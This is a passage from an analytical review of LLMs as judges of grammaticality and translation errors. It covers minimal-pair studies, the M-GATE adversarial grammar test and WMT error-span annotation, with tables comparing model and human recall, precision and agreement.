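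A judge flags a pair if it chooses the other sentence over the intended one or doesn't rate the intended one higher, so equal ratings count as a flag. A flag casts doubt on the pair's label, so recall and precision refer to rejected pairs rather than incorrect sentences.

To find out how many people a judge is worth, the researchers needed to score people in the same way. Comparing a speaker with a majority that includes that speaker's own vote would be too generous. Tang and Qu therefore shuffled the speakers for each pair and treated the first one, the first three and the first five as panels. The remaining speakers, 14 to 16 in English and seven in French, supplied the reference answer for both the panels and the LLM judges. A panel flagged a pair if most of its members didn't choose the intended sentence. Tang and Qu repeated the procedure with 1,000 different shuffles. (The alternative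 annotator test, a procedure for deciding whether an LLM can replace a human annotator, also compares the LLM with people whose answers have been held back.)

In the English results, agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge or panel preferred the same sentence as most of the remaining speakers did.

| English pairs | Recall | Precision | F1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One speaker | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.239 | 0.869 |
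| Three speakers | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.331 | 0.919 |
| Five speakers | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.365 | 0.934 |
| Gemini, forced choice | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.148 | 0.953 |
| Claude, forced choice | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.223 | 0.940 |
| GPT-6 Luna, forced choice | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.186 | 0.937 |
| Majority of the three | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.160 | 0.949 |
| Gemini, ratings | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.254 | 0.901 |
| Claude, ratings | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.208 | 0.827 |
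| GPT-6 Luna, ratings | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.150 | 0.812 |

The forced-choice judges agreed with the remaining speakers slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only about two to four of the 19 rejected pairs, while one person found about nine.

A judge that always chose the intended sentence would match the majority on about 95% of pairs, so high agreement is as easy to reach here as it was for the judge that never flags a sentence. The forced-choice judges nearly always chose the intended sentence. People had lower agreement because they sometimes went against labels that most other speakers supported. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 matched linguists' labels more often than speakers did.

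One person isn't a reliable detector either, since the others rejected only about one in six of the pairs that a single speaker flagged. Larger panels didn't find more of the rejected pairs, probably because speakers were closely divided on many of them, but they raised fewer false alarms, so precision doubled between one speaker and five. Tang and Qu used F1 to estimate how many speakers each judge was equivalent to. On the English pairs, every forced-choice judge scored lower than one speaker, and so did their majority vote. Gemini's ratings scored slightly higher than one speaker but lower than three.

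Asking for ratings at least doubled every judge's recall on the English pairs, but it also produced many more false alarms. Across English and French, the judges that gave ratings flagged between 5.4% and 23.2% of the pairs that at least three-quarters of speakers supported. Some of these pairs must have been flagged only because equal ratings counted as flags. When the researchers required the intended sentence to have the lower rating, recall fell, but their conclusions stayed the same.

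The forced-choice judges did better on the French pairs, finding 38% to 46% of the rejected ones, while a single speaker found 50%. Their F1 scores, 0.325 to 0.364, were higher than a single speaker's (0.304) but lower than a three-speaker panel's (0.409). This may be because the French labels follow official advice, which speakers and LLMs sometimes ignore in the same places. The rating judges found 68% to 75% of the rejected French pairs, more than any panel of speakers, but more than 80% of their flags were false alarms.

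Tang and Qu later tried a third prompt, showing the judge the labels and asking whether most native speakers would agree with them. English recall was 0.28 to 0.40, higher than with forced choice, but precision was generally lower. In their figures, F1 slightly exceeded that of a single speaker twice, for Gemini in English (0.244 against 0.239) and Claude in French (0.321 against 0.304), although they write that it never did.

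The English set has only 19 rejected pairs, so the ranking of judges and panels is uncertain. Before running the judges, Tang and Qu decided that a clear result would require the best judge's F1 to be lower than that of three speakers, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference that excluded zero. The best judge's F1 was 0.077 lower, but the interval ran from 0.304 lower to 0.150 higher, which counted as a "weak pass" under their rules.

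They excluded the French pairs from this test because the speakers' answers weren't consistent enough. To measure consistency, they split the speakers into random halves and compared each pair's support in one half with its support in the other. The rank correlation was 0.454 in French, below their minimum of 0.5, and 0.537 in English. The correlations may be low partly because most pairs had high support, which left little variation to correlate.

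The evidence against forced choice is stronger with a looser definition of a doubtful label. When Tang and Qu counted every pair with less than three-quarters support as doubtful, they had 50 such pairs in English and 255 in French. Every forced-choice judge then did clearly worse than three speakers in both languages. In English, the best forced-choice judge had an F1 of 0.236, compared with 0.525 for three speakers.

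### Plugs, paints and Pierre's friends

Four of the pairs in Tang and Qu show why judges and speakers can disagree. The last column counts the three forced-choice judges, their majority vote and the three rating judges.

| Intended sentence | Other sentence | Speakers choosing the intended one | Judges flagging the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Les copinages ont occupé la moitié de l'émission! | Les plugs ont occupé… | 92% | 6 of 7 |
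| …les matériaux que sont l'huile, l'acrylique et l'aquarelle. | …les médiums que sont… | 92% | 7 of 7 |
| La majorité des amis de Pierre organisent une fête… | …organise une fête… | 50% | 0 of 7 |
| James is pleasant to flee from. | James is apt to flee from. | 50% | 0 of 7 |

The first pair is about plugs taking up half of a show. In Quebec, "plug" can mean free publicity on the air, as it does in English. In *L'emprunt déconseillé plug*, the OQLF advises against the word and gives nearly the same sentence, with "pubs gratuites" (free ads) as the replacement. The test instead uses "copinages", which usually refers to favors between friends. It isn't an obvious way to say "plugs", but 11 of the 12 students chose it.

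Tang and Qu present this as a case where speakers prefer one word and LLMs the other. However, the students may have recognized "plugs" as a word that teachers tell them to avoid. Their task was to pick the well-written sentence, and they had been told which errors to look for, whereas the judges got only a short prompt. Beauchemin and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding anglicisms is often a question of style rather than grammar. If that is what happened, the students were applying a prescriptive standard, while the judges' choices reflected what sounds natural. A judge that accepts "plugs" in generated text is right if the question is how people in Quebec talk, but not if the text is for a government website.

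The second pair, about a painter who makes good use of oil, acrylic and watercolor, is similar. The OQLF discourages "médiums" in this sense because it comes from English. The intended sentence appears word for word in the OQLF's online article *Emploi déconseillé de l'emprunt médium*, so the LLM judges may have had both the sentence and the advice in their training data. All of them still preferred the version with "médiums" or rated it at least as high as the intended sentence.

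In the third pair, "the majority of Pierre's friends" takes a plural verb ("organisent") in one sentence and a singular verb ("organise") in the other. French allows both. According to the OQLF's *Accord du verbe avec la majorité ou la minorité*, the plural emphasizes the number of people and the singular treats them as a group. The students split evenly between the two sentences, and both seem correct, so the label is hard to defend. None of the judges flagged the pair. Equal ratings would have counted as a flag, so all three rating judges must have scored "organise" lower. A judge with this preference could mark a correct singular verb as an error when it labels sentences one at a time.

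The judges' choice is easier to defend on the pair about James. "James is pleasant to flee from" is grammatical, like "James is pleasant to talk to", although hardly anyone would say it. "James is apt to flee from" is incomplete, because it doesn't say what he flees from. Half of the speakers still chose the incomplete sentence, perhaps because the other makes so little sense. The judges that preferred the grammatical sentence were counted as missing a rejected label. Tang and Qu accept that a rejected label isn't necessarily wrong, and that speakers may reject one because of their dialect or the way the task was set up. Low recall therefore shows that a judge doesn't predict where speakers will disagree with the label, which doesn't always mean that it missed an error.

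### Judges that share preferences with the models under test

Developers use minimal pairs to test language models, so it matters whether a judge's false alarms are random or concentrated in pairs that models often get wrong. Tang and Qu tested ten open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on the English and French pairs. A model got a pair right if it assigned a higher probability to the sentence intended to be correct. The researchers then compared the models' accuracy on two groups of speaker-supported pairs, those that a judge had flagged and those that it had not.

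The main judge was Gemini with ratings, chosen because it had the highest F1 of any judge on the English pairs. The models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on the pairs it flagged than on the others (95% confidence interval 15.8 to 22.1). For the remaining judges, the gap was between 18.2 and 32.1 points. Every model was less accurate on the flagged pairs, regardless of the judge. For instance, only two of the ten models preferred "copinages" to "plugs".

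Most of this evidence comes from French, which accounts for 341 of the 364 flagged pairs. The gap on the English pairs alone was 15.7 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 28.9.

Deleting the flagged pairs would therefore make the test easier. It raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs made no difference. In French, Gemini's ratings flagged 426 pairs, a quarter of the set, but speakers had rejected only 85 of them. Another 27 pairs that speakers had rejected stayed in. The effect on one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, was typical:

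| French pairs in the test | Accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|
| All 1,693 | 87.9% |
| Without those that speakers rejected | 91.0% |
| Without those that Gemini's ratings flagged | 94.4% |

On the English set, the judge flagged only 31 pairs, and deleting them gave the same average accuracy as deleting the pairs that speakers rejected. The order of the models hardly changed in either language, so a developer who only wants to rank models would be little affected. The main harm is that the models seem closer to mastering the language than they are.

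The study doesn't show whether the same thing happens with generated text, but it is plausible. A model tends to write sentences that it assigns a high probability. If a judge rates those sentences as natural, it will tend to miss the errors the model makes most often, and the estimated error rate will be too low.

People's flags also tend to fall on pairs that are hard for models. Tang and Qu checked this after seeing their main result, again using the remaining speakers to decide which pairs had support. The models were 13.7 points less accurate on pairs that a single speaker flagged, and 21.7 points less accurate on those that a panel of three flagged. For pairs flagged by Gemini's ratings, the gap was 19.5 points by this method, only 5.8 more than for one speaker (interval 1.3 to 10.1), so most of it would have appeared with a human checker too. The forced-choice judges and their majority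 vote differed more from people. They flagged about as many supported pairs as a panel of three did, roughly one in 20, but the models were 27.5 to 32.2 points less accurate on them. Three of these four differences from the panel were statistically clear.

Tang and Qu repeated the study on the Dutch pairs, with the judges, prompts, models and criteria set in advance. Gemini's ratings flagged 50 pairs that speakers supported, and the ten models were on average 13.4 points less accurate on them (interval 5.4 to 21.1). Deleting every flagged pair raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than deleting random pairs did, but by no more than deleting the pairs that speakers rejected. Forced-choice judges again found fewer of the rejected pairs than one person did, with a recall of 0.15 to 0.43 against 0.49. This comparison is rough because each speaker rated one sentence of a pair, while the judges chose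 between the two.

The Dutch data give little support to the claim that LLM flags are more skewed than human ones. Pairs that a single human rater flagged were 8.5 points harder for the models. The gap was wider for all seven LLM judges, but clearly wider for only one, Gemini with forced choice, which had flagged just six supported pairs.

It isn't known why the judges and the tested models prefer the same sentences. Tang and Qu suggest that both learned from similar text, and that rare words may play a part, because a model assigns a low probability to an unusual word and a judge rates the sentence as unnatural for the same reason. They didn't test either idea. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) would allow a more direct test of the effect of rare words, since it recreates all 67 types of English pair with nouns, verbs and adjectives at three levels of frequency.

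Beauchemin and colleagues tested 77 open models on French pairs using sentence probabilities and found two types of pair that were difficult for all of them. One type contrasts a standard word with an anglicism or other discouraged term. The students' majority judgment matched the label on 81% of these pairs, and the best of the 11 models in the paper's main comparison matched it on 75%. The other type concerns prepositions without an object, as in "la poutre que Michel s'est cogné la tête contre" ("the beam that Michel hit his head on"). This sentence is labelled correct and the version with "elle" after "contre" is labelled wrong, although the paper's description of the rule suggests the opposite. The students' majority judgment matched the label on 84% of these pairs, while ten of the 11 models matched it on less than 50%.

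These two types can't explain the whole gap, because it stayed between 17.5 and 20.3 points whichever single type Tang and Qu left out. Word frequency probably can't explain the whole gap either. To reduce the influence of frequency, Suijkerbuijk and colleagues designed the Dutch pairs so that both sentences have the same words at the point where one becomes ungrammatical. The models were still less accurate on the Dutch pairs that the main judge flagged, though the gap was smaller than in French.

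## Difficult sentences written by linguists in 30 languages

M-GATE's grammar task asks models whether a single sentence contains an error, which is the kind of verdict researchers want from an LLM judge. It covers 53 models and 30 languages, from English and Chinese to Fijian and Dzongkha. However, linguists wrote the sentences to fool models, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a judge would do on generated text.

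### How sentences got into the test

Burkert and colleagues, who work for the translation company RWS, hired three professional linguists for each language. All were native or near-native speakers with at least five years' experience in translation or other language work. Each linguist was to write about 50 sentences, half with a grammatical error and half without. A web app sent each sentence, with M-GATE's yes/no question, to five models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. A sentence qualified if at least two models answered wrongly, by accepting an error or flagging a correct sentence.

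The researchers paid only for sentences that qualified, which gave the linguists a reason to submit dubious ones. To guard against this, the other two linguists for the language reviewed every sentence, and either could remove it. About 17% of the candidates failed this review, leaving 110 to 140 per language. From these, the researchers picked 50 incorrect and 50 correct sentences, preferring those that the most models had misjudged.

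They don't seem to have applied the two-model rule strictly. According to an appendix, the test included a third of the validated sentences that had fooled only one model and 9% of those that had fooled none.

Choosing sentences this way greatly lowers the scores. A model that judges 950 of 1,000 sentences correctly would score zero on a test made up of the other 50. M-GATE is less extreme because most of the models it tests weren't on the panel, but models tend to make the same mistakes. Two panel members, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, came near the bottom of the ranking. Qwen3 235B, which wasn't on the panel, came last, presumably because it makes the same kinds of mistakes as the panel.

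The researchers also tried to keep the correct and incorrect sentences equally long, with mixed success. In Kinyarwanda, the median incorrect sentence has 24 characters and the median correct one has 54, so guessing from length alone would give the right answer for 90 of the 100 sentences. They checked nine models on the four languages with the biggest length differences and found no consistent sign that the models benefited from them.

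### Errors that the panel missed

The test sentences are private, to keep them out of training data, but Burkert and colleagues published some that they had left out of the test. At least three of the five panel models accepted each of these:

| Language | Sentence | Meaning | Correction | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen. | We were supposed to go to Thailand. | Thaimaahan | 3 of 5 |
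| Czech | Musíme se vyvarovat těmto zbytečným chybám v budoucnu. | In future, we must avoid these unnecessary mistakes. | těchto zbytečných chyb | 3 of 5 |
| Khmer | ខ្ញុំទិញខោអាវពីរក្បាល។ | I bought two outfits. | ឈុត instead of ក្បាល | 4 of 5 |
| Fijian | Keitou sa kana na ika ka siwa e na mataka. | We ate the fish caught that morning. | kania | 3 of 5 |

The Finnish sentence needs the illative, the case for movement into a place. The correct form of "Thaimaa" ("Thailand") is "Thaimaahan", because the word is a compound ending in "maa" ("land"), whose illative is "maahan". People who write "Thaimaaseen" are treating the compound as one long word and giving it the ending used for longer words such as "vapaa" ("free"), which becomes "vapaaseen".

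In Czech, the verb determines the case of its object. "Vyvarovat se" takes the genitive, but the sentence has the dative, which would be correct with "vyhnout se", a verb with nearly the same meaning.

Khmer speakers put a classifier after a number when counting things, much as English speakers say "two *sheets* of paper". The Khmer sentence has a classifier that doesn't go with clothing. The Fijian error concerns transitivity, which is whether a verb takes an object. "Kana" means to eat, without saying what, and "kania" means to eat something. The Fijian sentence is a little like "we dined the fish".

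The linguists meant the correct sentences to look wrong. tcworld's *How well do AI models really master different languages?* gives an English example: "Everything I told you is what I thought I had said I would." It is grammatical if the reader supplies "tell you" at the end. Many native speakers would probably hesitate over it, and some would mark it as incorrect if asked how natural it sounds.

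### Scores near chance

Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026, many of them both with and without reasoning (working through a problem before answering). The best two, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each had an average Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.36, where 0 is chance, and got about 68% of the sentences right. With each model at its best setting, the median MCC was −0.02, and 29 models scored zero or less.

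The last column below follows from recall and specificity, because half of the sentences contain an error.

| | Recall | Specificity | Sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.58 | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 55% |
| Average of 53 models | 0.44 | 0.54 | 45% |

On average, the models flagged 44% of the incorrect sentences and 46% of the correct ones, so a flag was not evidence of an error.

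The scores depend heavily on how many panel models a sentence had fooled:

| Panel models fooled | Median MCC | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.35 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The scores depend partly on how good the linguists were at writing sentences that fool models. Every score would have been higher if the linguists had been less good at this.

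The ranking is also misleading for scores near or below zero. Mistral Large 3 had an MCC of exactly 0 in 29 of the 30 languages, which almost certainly means it gave the same answer to every sentence. It still ranked above GPT-5.4 without reasoning, which scored −0.16. GPT-5.4 is the more useful judge, since it can tell correct sentences from incorrect ones when they are easier.

TrainAI, the part of RWS that built the test, titled its press release *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026). The title is true of these sentences but easy to misread. tcworld reports that Meta's Muse Spark got only 23% of the Fijian sentences right. A model that knew no Fijian and guessed would get about half right. To get 23%, a model has to be wrong in a consistent way, which is likely on a test made of sentences that other models got wrong. The tcworld article describes the sentences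 as tricky but doesn't mention how much better models do on easier ones.

A model's skill in using a language only weakly predicted its skill in judging it. M-GATE also has a translation task, and the correlation between models' scores on the two tasks was 0.56. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning was the best translator but had a grammar MCC of only 0.18. The cost of a run was an even weaker predictor of its grammar score, with a rank correlation of 0.44. Claude Opus 4.6 at its most expensive setting cost about $240 to run on the grammar sentences and scored 0.17, while Gemini 3.5 Flash with minimal reasoning cost about 23 cents and scored 0.19.

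### The same models on easier sentences

To see how much of this was due to the choice of sentences, Burkert and colleagues tested five models on 541 validated sentences they hadn't used, with up to ten incorrect and ten correct sentences from each of the 30 languages.

| Model | MCC on the 541 sentences | MCC on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
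| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.68 | −0.16 |

If half the sentences are correct and half are incorrect, an MCC of 0.94 corresponds to about 97% right answers, and 0.68 to about 84%. This is good evidence that the models can detect many grammatical errors, and that the low scores on the main test come from how its sentences were selected.

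The 541 sentences are an easy sample, because Burkert and colleagues included only sentences that at most one of the five panel models had misjudged, although they describe them as typical errors chosen without regard to difficulty. The models' scores on the full set of linguists' sentences would fall between the two columns. Neither column is a safe estimate for generated text, because models may make quite different kinds of mistakes from the ones linguists think of.

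Even the best score in the table wouldn't make a judge's flags reliable where errors are rare. If one sentence in 100 contained an error and a judge's recall and specificity were both 0.97, about three out of four flags would be false alarms.

### Do models under-flag?

Burkert and colleagues conclude that models tend to accept errors rather than raise false alarms. The difference is small. Missed errors outnumbered false alarms by about 1.2 to 1, and the average model flagged 45 sentences in 100 when 50 contained an error. The two best models had the opposite tendency and flagged too many sentences.

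Burkert and colleagues argue that this difference comes from the models and not from the test's deliberately difficult sentences, which could produce it by themselves if the incorrect ones were harder than the correct ones. In most languages, the linguists found it harder to write correct sentences that models flagged than incorrect sentences that models accepted. This was before the researchers picked the final 100, so they regard it as independent evidence that models miss errors more readily than they raise false alarms.

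It is some evidence, but the linguists' difficulty may have another cause. They were instructed to read articles about mistakes that native speakers make, which gave them plenty of ideas for incorrect sentences. There are far fewer articles about correct sentences that look wrong.

The linguists' difficulty also undermines the argument. If they had fewer correct sentences that fooled models, the researchers had to use easier ones, which would make the correct half of the test easier than the incorrect half. The paper's figures suggest that this happened. In a separate check, the researchers ignored one panel model at a time and counted how many test sentences had still fooled at least two of the other four. Depending on the model left out, 82% to 92% of the incorrect sentences had fooled at least two, but only 61% to 68% of the correct ones had. The incorrect sentences had therefore fooled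 more of the panel to begin with. This imbalance could account for the entire ratio of 1.2 to 1.

False alarms weren't rare either. Of the valid correct sentences left out of the test, 35% had been wrongly flagged by two or more panel models. This isn't an estimate for ordinary text, because the linguists wrote the sentences to provoke false alarms. Burkert and colleagues give no matching figure for the unused incorrect sentences, so we can't tell from this which mistake is more common. Recall and specificity for the 541 easier sentences would help answer that, but the paper reports only the MCC.

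### Mistakes that native speakers make

Burkert and colleagues suggest that models flag too few errors partly because of their training data. Many of the incorrect sentences contain mistakes that native speakers often make, so the same mistakes appear in that data. A model trained on many examples of a wrong form may treat it as normal, even though it breaks the prescriptive standard.

This is plausible for the Finnish and Czech examples, where the wrong form has an obvious source in the language itself. It is less convincing for the Fijian one. Fijian makes up about 0.0001% of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, so models may have been trained on too little Fijian to learn the difference between "kana" and "kania". The linguists could also use mistakes that learners make, and the paper doesn't separate these from native speakers' mistakes.

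Burkert and colleagues call their explanation only "likely", and this test can't confirm it, because they assumed it when they designed the test. They told the linguists that models can miss mistakes that are common online, and asked them to look for such mistakes, so it isn't surprising that the errors the models missed were often common ones. A proper check, which they didn't do, would compare how often each wrong form and its correct form appear in a large collection of text, then see whether models miss the common mistakes more often than the rare ones.

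The effect of reasoning offers a little indirect support. GPT-5.5's MCC rose from −0.07 without reasoning to 0.16 with medium reasoning and 0.18 with high. Perhaps its quick answers depend on whether a sentence looks familiar, while reasoning lets it recall and apply the rule. Most models improved with reasoning, but some got much worse. Grok 4.20 fell from 0.20 to −0.03, and Mistral Small 4 from 0.06 to −0.22. The way the sentences were selected may also have favored reasoning, since at least three of the five panel models answered without it, and quick answers tend to be wrong on these sentences.

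The explanation also doesn't cover the false alarms, which were nearly half of the models' mistakes. It could perhaps be extended to some of them. If most people write the wrong form, a model may flag the right one because it is less common. Burkert and colleagues don't make this argument, and there are too few published examples to test it.

### Linguists' rules and speakers' judgments

The labels in M-GATE represent a prescriptive standard as professional linguists apply it. The researchers chose languages with a settled written standard and an authority that sets the rules. They left out Kurdish, for example, because it has two competing standards. Choosing languages this way makes the labels easier to defend, but it doesn't show how far other native speakers would agree with them.

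No native speakers took the test for comparison. The linguists' reviews don't give a human score either, because the linguists were looking for faulty items rather than judging the sentences independently. They saw each sentence's label and explanation, and could see each other's responses.

A human score would matter a lot here, because many native speakers will presumably accept a sentence containing a mistake they often make themselves. An LLM judge that also accepts it would lose a point in M-GATE but agree with most of the annotators in an ordinary check. In the 2025 study by Dentella and colleagues, native speakers matched only 76.1% of the labels on difficult English constructions. They might do worse on M-GATE's sentences, and the best models might beat them.

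The scores can't be compared across languages, because each language has its own 100 sentences. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an MCC of 0.60 in Brazilian Portuguese and −0.04 in Japanese, but this may just be because the Japanese linguists found harder sentences. Models can be compared fairly within a language, and their ranking there can differ from the overall one. Grok 4.20 without reasoning did best in Japanese, with 0.38, but scored −0.15 in English.

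Small differences between judges in one language are still a weak basis for choosing between them, because with 100 sentences, chance alone can move an MCC by about 0.2 in either direction. The researchers also ran each model three times at its default setting, and its best and worst results in a language typically differed by 22 percentage points, about twice what they expected from chance.

Finally, models probably flagged some of the incorrect sentences for the wrong reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 42% of the correct sentences. If it reported nonexistent errors equally often in the incorrect sentences, it found the real error in only about 62% of them, although it flagged 78%. The true figure is probably higher than 62%, because the linguists chose correct sentences that tend to cause false alarms. For the average model, nonexistent errors could account for all the incorrect sentences it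 flagged.

According to their instructions, the linguists could check this by correcting the error and asking the model again. If it still answered "yes", its first answer probably had nothing to do with the error. The linguists could then submit the corrected version as one of their error-free sentences if it fooled at least two models.

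## Errors marked in machine translations

Errors in machine translations are made by a program, so they are closer to the errors in generated text than those that linguists wrote deliberately for M-GATE. Human labels are also plentiful, because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds yearly competitions in which people mark the errors in translations. However, these people compare each translation with the original, so they mark wrong meanings as well as bad grammar.

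### From marked spans to sentence labels

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the two methods that WMT uses. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators highlight each error span, label it minor or major, and score the translation from 0% to 100%. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators also choose a category for each span, such as punctuation. The score is instead calculated from the spans, by subtracting one point for each minor error and five for each major one.

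One can turn marked spans into sentence labels by counting a segment as incorrect if it has at least one span. A segment is the text that annotators judge as a unit, which may be a sentence or a paragraph. The 2026 competition asks participants for such a label directly. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a prompted GPT-4.1 mini lists the errors in three passes. The system then merges the lists and labels a segment error-free if no errors remain.

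Under this rule, one slightly awkward word counts as much as a reversed meaning. A missing phrase may go uncounted because there is no text to highlight. Two annotators can also label the same segment incorrect because of different errors. In one Spanish translation, "Kari nodded, a sad glint in her light blue eyes" became "Kari nodó, un deslumbramiento triste en sus ojos azules claros". A human annotator marked "nodó", which isn't the Spanish for "nodded". OpenAI's o3-mini instead marked "deslumbramiento triste", roughly "sad dazzlement".

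ESA also makes language errors hard to study separately. Its spans have no categories, so the data doesn't show whether a span marks a wrong case ending or a wrong date. Severity ratings don't separate language errors from mistranslations either, because a mistranslation can be minor and a grammatical error can make a sentence unreadable.

### Six models and 2,854 translations

The Spanish example comes from *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), which compared six models with the people who had marked errors in translations for WMT in 2024. The researchers drew ten English segments for each of nine target languages and took every available translation, 2,854 in all, with an average length of 26 words. Their results cover only eight languages, leaving out German, and *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026), which reuses the sample, also lists eight.

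Kasner and colleagues describe the annotators as professional translators but don't say whether they were native speakers of the target languages. Translators often work into their first language, so many of the annotators probably were native speakers, but their labels can't simply substitute for native speakers' labels.

Cohen's kappa needs a fixed list of items to label, which spans don't provide, so the researchers measured overlap instead. Each span's score is the share of its characters that the other side also marked. Precision is the average score of the model's spans, and recall is the average score of the translators' spans. If a translator marks ten characters and the model marks those ten plus the next ten, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. A stricter version counts overlap only if both sides also chose the same severity, but the table uses the more lenient version.

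| Annotator | Segments left unmarked | Spans per segment | F1 against translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 66.0% | 0.7 | |
| Llama 3.3 | 6.2% | 2.3 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 1.7 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.6% | 1.4 | 0.37 |
| o3-mini | 35.8% | 1.1 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.3% | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 50.0% | 0.8 | 0.30 |

The overlap was low for every model. When severity had to match, the best F1 was 0.26. The number of spans a model marked in a segment also correlated only weakly with the number the translators marked, at 0.30 for Claude and less for the other models. Gamma, which measures agreement between the two sets of spans after aligning them and allowing for chance, was at most 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement.

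All six models over-flagged, though by very different amounts. Gemini marked about as many spans as the translators (2,181 against 2,090) but spread them over half of the segments instead of a third, a difference that comparing only error totals would miss. These models are old by now, and prompt wording also affects how many errors a model reports.

Kasner and colleagues didn't check how many of the models' extra marks on translations were justified, because they didn't know most of the languages well enough. They did check 216 marks by hand on two other tasks, which were finding propaganda techniques in news articles and finding errors in short texts generated from data, such as weather forecasts. They judged 49.5% of these marks correct and another 9% partly correct, but these figures can't be applied to translations. Models often chose the wrong category for a real problem or marked a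 rounded number as an error. Occasionally a model marked a passage and then wrote that nothing was wrong with it.

### A ceiling on agreement

The shares of unmarked segments limit how often the models and translators can have agreed on sentence labels, even without the individual labels. Suppose translators leave 66 of 100 segments unmarked and a model leaves 27. Even if all 27 are among the 66, the model has marked 39 segments that the translators didn't, so they can agree on at most 61. In general,

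highest possible raw agreement = 1 − |share unmarked by humans − share unmarked by the model|.

Precision has a similar upper limit, reached when the model marks every segment that the translators marked. This limit equals the share of segments the translators marked divided by the share the model marked. The next table applies both formulas to each language's figures, averaging across the six models.

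| Target language | Left unmarked by models | Left unmarked by translators | Highest possible raw agreement | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 14.3% | 18.3% | 96% | 95% |
| Spanish | 38.9% | 70.3% | 69% | 49% |
| Russian | 25.9% | 58.7% | 67% | 56% |
| Ukrainian | 25.4% | 64.3% | 61% | 48% |
| Czech | 27.0% | 66.1% | 61% | 46% |
| Hindi | 26.2% | 71.2% | 55% | 39% |
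| Chinese | 34.6% | 85.1% | 50% | 23% |
| Japanese | 28.7% | 87.5% | 41% | 18% |

The ceilings apply to the six models' average agreement, so a single model could exceed them. They are approximate because they assume that both shares describe the same segments. The translators' spans total 2,405 across the eight languages, but the overall count is 2,090, so some of the human figures probably cover additional segments.

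Even so, these models did poorly as judges. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the translators on 87.5% of the Japanese segments, more than twice the models' highest possible agreement. It would also beat the models' highest possible agreement in every other language except Icelandic and Russian. Even if the models had flagged every Japanese segment the translators marked, fewer than one in five of their flags would have matched the translators' marks.

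### Why Icelandic is different

The ceiling for Icelandic is 96% mainly because the translators marked so many errors. They highlighted 2.5 spans per segment in Icelandic, compared with 0.2 in Japanese and 0.7 in Czech. The share of segments they marked ranged from 12.5% in Japanese to 81.7% in Icelandic, while the models flagged between 61% and 86% of segments in every language.

The most likely reason is that the Icelandic translations were worse. Lavie and colleagues note that near-perfect translations are most common in languages with plenty of training data, while even the best systems struggle with other languages. Each language also had its own annotators, so the Icelandic annotators may have been stricter. The data can't separate the two explanations.

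The models and the translators both marked errors in so many Icelandic segments that their labels would have matched on about 73% of them by chance. The error spans they marked matched poorly. With severity counted, F1 ranged from 0.145 for Icelandic to 0.209 for Japanese across the eight languages. The models marked fewer errors in Icelandic than the translators did, 1.9 per segment, so they missed some even though they flagged slightly more segments.

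The same pattern appears with a different tool and newer translations. *In the Blind* (2026) compares error spans marked by humans in WMT's 2025 competition with those marked by xCOMET, a model trained to find translation errors, not a prompted judge. For each human span, xCOMET marked about ten times as many spans in Chinese and Japanese as in Icelandic.

### Errors that translators miss

Some of the models' extra flags may be right, because translators miss errors too. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) tested a more careful procedure (RATE), in which highly skilled professional translators annotate the text. They found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked. WMT's spans covered only 21% of the errors that the RATE translators found.

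If WMT's annotators generally miss that much, many of the segments they left unmarked contain errors, and the true ceilings could be much higher than those in the table. But the models may not have found those errors. xCOMET and an LLM judge based on GPT-4o each covered more than 80% of the errors marked in WMT, but only 33% to 44% of those marked in RATE. These figures measure only coverage, not how many of the extra flags were right, so marking every word would score 100%.

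Two people annotated most of the translations in the 2025 WMT competition, which allows another check on the human labels. Lavie and colleagues scored the second annotator against the first, the same way they scored the automatic systems. They used F1 over characters, with half credit for errors marked with the wrong severity. The table gives the results for translations from English into six languages. AIP, the only main entry that prompted an LLM without further training, used OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

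| Target language | Second annotator | AIP | xCOMET-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 38.2% | 14.6% | 28.7% |
| Ukrainian | 36.9% | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| Russian | 26.4% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Czech | 18.2% | 9.9% | 10.6% |
| Chinese | 12.3% | 8.9% | 6.8% |
| Japanese | 12.0% | 10.1% | 5.9% |

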